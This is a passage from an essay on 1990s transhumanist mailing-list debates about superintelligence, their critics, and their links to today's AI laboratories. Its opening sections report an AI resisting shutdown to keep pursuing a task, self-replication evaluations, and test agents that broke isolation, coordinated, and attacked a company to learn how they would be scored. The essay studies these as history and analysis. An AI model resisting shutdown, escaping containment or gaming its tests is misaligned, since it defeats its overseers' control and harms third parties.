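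Drexler and the post are partly discussing different things. Drexler denies that training produces a lasting wish to survive, but the post's argument requires only that a system pursue its task persistently. That was enough for the tree-planting AI to start interfering with its owner. Drexler's better answer is his proposal to keep tasks short and limited. It can work only where people adopt it, and they have an obvious reason not to, since they don't have to supervise an agent that finishes a long job by itself.

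### Copying and breaking in

An AI that could copy itself to other computers would be much harder to switch off. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on the skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power and money. Success rates in its tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But the evaluators ask the models to attempt these tasks, so the results don't show whether models would try to copy themselves without being asked.

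In the formula for the tree-planting AI, this skill would reduce f, the chance of a shutdown if the AI interferes. An AI would still need a goal worth interfering for, which could come from a long task or from a person who orders it to spread. An escaped program could start the kind of evolution that Leitl described, whatever its goal.

The most serious incident so far doesn't seem to have been about survival. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, exchanging messages that their isolation should have prevented. METR investigated what the agents had done and written, and reported in August that they seemed to want mainly to understand how the test would score them, and less to steal the answers.

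METR had to infer this from the agents' behaviour and written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused the attack. If the inference is right, the agents had found a means to an end, as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted, but the means was information about the scoring. Den Otter had expected a mind to threaten other people once it reasoned its way to self-interest, whereas these agents attacked a company while trying to do well in a test.

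## Critics who called the debate religion or projection

While people on the lists mostly asked whether arguments about future minds were sound, their critics more often asked why anyone would want to believe them. Some thought belief in the Singularity was religious prophecy in technical language. Others thought the participants read their own politics and temperaments into imaginary minds, or that the discussion served the rich and drew on objectionable ideas such as eugenics.

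Explaining why people believe something doesn't settle whether it is true. A man may think his train leaves at nine because he wants it to, and it may still leave at nine. But friends who know he tends to believe what he wants have good reason to check the timetable.

### Joy, Lanier and the Stanford symposium

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared the forecasts because he believed them. *Why the future doesn't need us*, his essay for *Wired* (Joy, 2000), dates his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He argues that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products can copy themselves, while a bomb explodes only once. A small group might also be able to make these products with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require.

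Drexler had proposed defending the Earth with a shield of nanomachines. Joy replied that the shield might attack living things, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He saw no realistic choice except "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain kinds of research. His main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States had abandoned on its own before the treaty of 1972. That precedent is a poor basis for trust, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. But Joy recognised that governments would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, since companies were developing these technologies for profit.

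He said little about what intelligent robots would want. He thought it was only "a small step" from one such robot to a species that makes evolved copies of itself. Leitl and Yudkowsky disputed this step later that year.

Douglas Hofstadter brought Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and others together at Stanford on 1 April 2000. Zero Powers (2000) forwarded the invitation to the Extropians in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?*. In *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, a transcript of one of the talks, the speaker, evidently Moravec, answers Joy that societies develop defences much as bodies do. He says that people cope even though knowledge of how to make dynamite has spread everywhere, and that if somebody released an engineered disease, a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it. He puts the chance of halting these technologies at "essentially zero", because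 a company that slightly improves one process grows at its rivals' expense.

The comparison with immune systems is less reassuring than he suggested. Immune systems evolved over a very long time, during which countless organisms without them died. Having a thousand times as many researchers would help only if the disease progressed slowly enough for them to do their work.

The other speakers had different views. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, thought that nobody understood intelligence well enough to build it soon. Kevin Kelly expected machines to fill many specialised roles, as calculators have, without replacing people. In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he counts the future in 25-year generations. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, replying to Joy's essay, recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every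 home and pessimists an apocalypse.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the forecasts themselves. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) lists six beliefs that he calls "cybernetic totalism". The first is that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, and the last is that computers will become masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. He calls this last belief an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, but his main objection to it is technical.

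Lanier's laptop took an hour to index his files. Ten years later, his new one was far faster but took all night. Lanier explains that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. For example, if the work grows with the square of the size, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem only a thousand times larger. Large programs also fill up with old code that nobody dares to change. The parts of a system that change quickly also tend not to change very much, just as germs soon become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

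So Lanier concluded that computers would not become expert engineers if the previous half century of software was any guide. It was a poor guide because, although programmers had failed to write such abilities by hand, they later learned to train networks on enormous numbers of examples. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. Lanier had allowed for this possibility, saying only that faster chips would not be enough "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

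The Extropians and their friends disagreed about Lanier's essay. On the list, Dan Fabulich called it "a fantastically good piece of work". The editor who introduced it in Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"* summarized its argument as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded", and admitted that this was uncharitable. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that subjective experience is real and important.

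### The Rapture for nerds

Many evangelical Christians expect the Rapture, when Christ will take believers up to heaven. The joke that the Singularity is the same event for programmers seems to come from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*. Shalizi, in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, quotes it from the 1998 edition as "the Rapture for nerds". In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion of their novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a reader also traces the title to MacLeod, "approximately". Red Herring (1999) reported that the Extropians had a similar joke, calling the coming changes "the technorapture".

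In MacLeod's book the event does happen, although people usually quote the phrase to suggest that it won't. The nerds upload themselves, take apart a moon of Jupiter and become minds as large as a million human ones. Their critics object to what the nerds do to everyone else.

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made the comparison more carefully in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses describe people who feel alienated from a corrupt world and expect God to replace it with a perfect one, where they will have purified bodies. Geraci finds the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil, with evolution or technical progress in place of God and computers providing the new bodies. In *There and Back Again*, he argues that novels such as Stross's *Accelerando* have helped to spread this "transhumanist salvation". Stross might not see his novel that way. In AFP's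 *Sci-fi writer Charles Stross’ dark take on Silicon Valley ‘religion’*, he describes it as an attempt to capture the future shock he felt as an overworked programmer close to a breakdown.

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, was much harsher and called the movement a "Robot Cult". Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, matches three attributes of God with three promises of technology: omniscience with superintelligence, omnipotence with "superlongevity", and perfect goodness with "superabundance". Omnipotence and superlongevity are a poor match, since something can live for ages and still be powerless. A later article by Carrico replaces superlongevity with "supercapacitation".

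Carrico points out that theologians have never reconciled God's attributes with one another. For instance, a being that can do anything seems unable to know everything that will happen. He thinks hopes for technology draw their emotional force from these impossible ideals and their practical content from ordinary things such as knowledge, health care and shared wealth.

The contradictions Carrico mentions come from the word "everything". A superintelligence, as the lists defined it, need only be far more capable than any human. Chess programs beat every human player although nobody has solved chess. Cannon (2009) replies similarly in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, agreeing with Carrico that such exaggerations are nonsensical and harmful but denying that transhumanism depends on them. Cannon is a religious transhumanist, so the comparison with religion does not embarrass him.

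Carrico's schema is still a useful test, because people on the lists did go from describing superintelligent minds as "much more capable" to describing them as nearly divine. For example, Yudkowsky was certain early on that the Powers would be ethical, and Clemmensen described a superintelligence limited only by physics.

Other subscribers held views that fit the religious pattern poorly. In September 1998, in the debate recorded by Finney and colleagues, Michael Lorrey argued that nobody would ever reach the Singularity, so his version had no last day or salvation. He saw the Singularity as the limit of what a person at a given level of intelligence can imagine, which recedes as people become more intelligent.

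Commenters debated the charge that belief in the Singularity is religious below Carrico's post *The Superlative Summary* (2007). One, who signed as "Utilitarian", granted that talk of immortality was unrealistic, that some AI developers had made extreme predictions for years, and that Singularity believers and religious people had some of the same motives. But he argued that one still has to examine the substance of the claims, since people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for the same motive and only the antibiotics work.

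Another commenter, jimf, answered that nobody inside the movement could examine it impartially because it was a cult, meaning a group whose leader is considered infallible and beyond challenge. The lists were not a cult by that definition, since Den Otter, Leitl, Hanson and Hibbard contradicted Yudkowsky at length, and he eventually repudiated most of his own early proposals. Jimf's point about credulity was better. He recalled that a subscriber had told SL4 in 2004, apparently in earnest, that he had "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI, and that nobody seemed to find this outrageous. Utilitarian agreed that the chance of such a disaster was close to zero.

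Jimf also quoted a rule of Bertrand Russell's that when a mistake would be utterly disastrous, people should act only if they think they are probably right. Utilitarian objected that this would rule out most political work, since one person's chance of changing a policy is closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. The rule would allow a petition, though, because a failed petition is not a disaster. It would forbid the Sysop, an irreversible project, over most of Yudkowsky's 10% to 70% range, unless doing nothing was at least as dangerous. Yudkowsky thought it was. Comparing his views to religion cannot settle whether he was right, because that depends on evidence about AI and nanotechnology.

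### Reading oneself into the machines

Yudkowsky's biblical parody of 18 September 1998, which Finney and colleagues preserve, shows that participants knew they might be projecting their own outlooks onto the future. He mocks Vinge as well as the economist and the cognitive engineer. Vinge, a mathematician, finds the Singularity self-referential and therefore unknowable. Drexler, who designs machines that work in billionths of a second, speaks of very fast intelligence. Science-fiction authors who have seen the government bungle the space programme predict that a lack of infrastructure will defeat the superintelligent. People who study how ideas spread dismiss the Singularity as "another apocalypse meme", so the parody also includes the charge that the debate was religious. Yudkowsky writes that the Singularity is "known to many after their own prejudices" and that nobody knows the whole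 truth.

Yudkowsky included himself among the prejudiced, as someone who put intelligence above everything else because he loved it. He knew about this bias but still had it. A little over two hours before he posted the parody, he had told the list that he believed the Singularity would happen "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

There is some evidence that personal values influenced the predictions about motives. Den Otter, who cared most about his own survival, expected superintelligences to care most about theirs. jimf quoted an interview in which Peter Voss, an AI developer, said that the philosophy of Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness, had inspired crucial parts of his theory of intelligence. But Rand's view of free will implied that no machine could think as humans do, and Voss spent months working out why she was wrong.

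Hanson (2000) discussed the stereotype in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, noting that the novel's villains were "people like us" and that their crime was selfishness. He admitted that people on the list struck outsiders as more selfish than average, less cultured, and more interested in things than in people.

However, if politics had determined what the participants expected, they should have agreed more. Den Otter's egoists, Yudkowsky's Sysop and Bradbury's stay-at-home minds all came from one largely libertarian movement. Yudkowsky was a mild libertarian, yet his Sysop was an all-powerful guardian, so he was not simply projecting his politics.

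The charge works best against arguments that need an unstated premise about what a mind enjoys or fears, such as Den Otter's claim that an AI would install pleasure in itself. It has less force against Leitl's argument from selection, which would apply just as well to bacteria. It also doesn't apply to the tree-planting AI, whose reason to avoid being switched off follows from the numbers it is given, so a reader can check the reasoning without knowing anything about who wrote it.

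Lanier broadened the charge from the Extropians to people in general. He advised anyone sure they could recognise a superintelligence to visit a dog show first and listen to how owners talk about their pets. He also argued that a computer can pass for intelligent because people lower their own standards. Americans, for example, take out loans they don't need so that they get a good rating from a simple credit-scoring program. His argument is a reason to interpret the recent shutdown tests cautiously, since one researcher may see a fear of death in a model's plea to stay on, while another who expects a mere tool may see none. Experiments that change one condition at a time, such as the wording of an order, depend less on the researcher's interpretation.

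Lanier's speculation about Alan Turing shows how easily the charge can be wrong. He wondered whether Turing argued for thinking machines to escape his suffering after a court made him take hormones for being homosexual. But Turing published his famous paper on the subject in 1950, two years before his trial.

### Money, power and eugenics

Lanier's own fear was about wealth. He expected the richest people to gain faster than everyone else and eventually to buy better children and near-immortality. He thought bad software would keep these things too expensive for the rest. Hibbard raised this concern, too, within the debate, in his warnings about who would own the machines.

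Carrico's main objection was political. In a summary quoted by P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he writes that such talk has a "disproportionate and deranging influence" on public decisions about technology. He says it encourages panic and greed, presents complicated developments as an apocalypse, and draws attention from present needs to an imagined future. Utilitarian suspected that part of this criticism was aimed at people who did not share Carrico's political values, whatever they believed about technology. Carrico came close to confirming this when he wrote that critics who rejected his commitment to democracy were probably reactionaries.

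Geraci argued that grand promises bring roboticists prestige and research money. This is plausible, and historians can examine it. These rewards don't show that the promises are false, since a company also profits from a vaccine that works, but they are a reason to get estimates from people who gain nothing from such promises.

First Things' *Toward Dystopia*, a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, notes that transhumanist ideas were first associated with twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres based a much larger argument on this history in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism,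 cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inherited eugenic ideals and now drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

The mailing lists contain evidence for part of this criticism. In 1996, Bostrom claimed in a message to the Extropians that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the message. In the 1998 debate, Lorrey drew a chart that ranked creatures from animal to superhuman, and wrote that people on the list would see those outside internet culture as savages living "a near-animal existence". Damien Broderick replied that this must be why outsiders spoke of list members in awe as geeks and nerds.

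These messages do show contempt for supposedly less intelligent people, and that attitude matters when somebody proposes to decide whose wishes a superintelligence should serve. They don't affect the argument that most goals give a machine a reason to stay in operation, because that argument has no premise about heredity or race. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, and doctors can use correlation to test a drug without endorsing his politics.

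Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should do. They would rather have engineers build systems for well-defined tasks. This argument does not depend on what they say about Huxley. Drexler's proposal to keep AI tasks short and limited is much the same advice.

Grouping seven movements under one name also hides changes within them. Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, describes one such change in the 2021 study *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*. The Extropians of the 1990s promised limitless growth, while many of their successors studied how technology could end humanity, so people who agreed about what might be possible could want opposite policies.

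In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker contends that dreams of superintelligence and space empires rest on bad science and help technology billionaires justify their power. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, reviews the book together with Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity*, which sets transhumanists beside people who would welcome human extinction for nature's sake. Ćirković calls this pairing a "false symmetry". He is the astronomer who wrote with Bradbury in 2006, so he is hardly neutral, but his argument should still be judged on its merits. Wanting people to become something greater is different from wanting them gone, though Joy feared that the first might lead to the second.

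### From the lists to the laboratories

In his post about MacLeod's novel, Hanson answered the fear of selfish nerds by saying they would stay "largely powerless". He thought stories of a few nerds taking over the world from an obscure laboratory were fantasy, because large organisations are coalitions of many kinds of people. He thought his friends might, at most, make others pay attention to what was coming.

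First Things records that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and became an Oxford philosopher. In 2005 he started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Anders Sandberg, another veteran of the Extropians list, joined him there. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote together on the blog Overcoming Bias from 2006, and Yudkowsky's essays there became the foundation of LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009.

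Utilitarian wrote in a 2007 comment on *The Superlative Summary* that the Singularity Institute might succeed if rich individuals such as the investor Peter Thiel made a major effort. He also hoped that published research would persuade future corporate projects to take safety seriously. Thiel supported the institute. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Thiel through the institute's annual conference, and he became an early investor in their new company, DeepMind. Legg had worked for Goertzel around 2000. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, also invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

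The evidence for the link to OpenAI comes partly from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, since by then Yudkowsky wanted such companies to stop, but DeepMind's history supports the claim about its funding.

A few subscribers' ideas influenced who founded and funded the leading laboratories, which is more influence than Hanson expected. This also complicates the charge that the talk served the industry's interests. Yudkowsky's warnings helped create companies that he then tried to stop, which is poor evidence that he wrote them for the companies' benefit. Hanson was right about the rest. The methods that made language models work came mainly from academic and corporate research on neural networks, not from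 the lists, and the laboratories grew large on money from ordinary investors and customers, most of whom had never heard of the Extropians.
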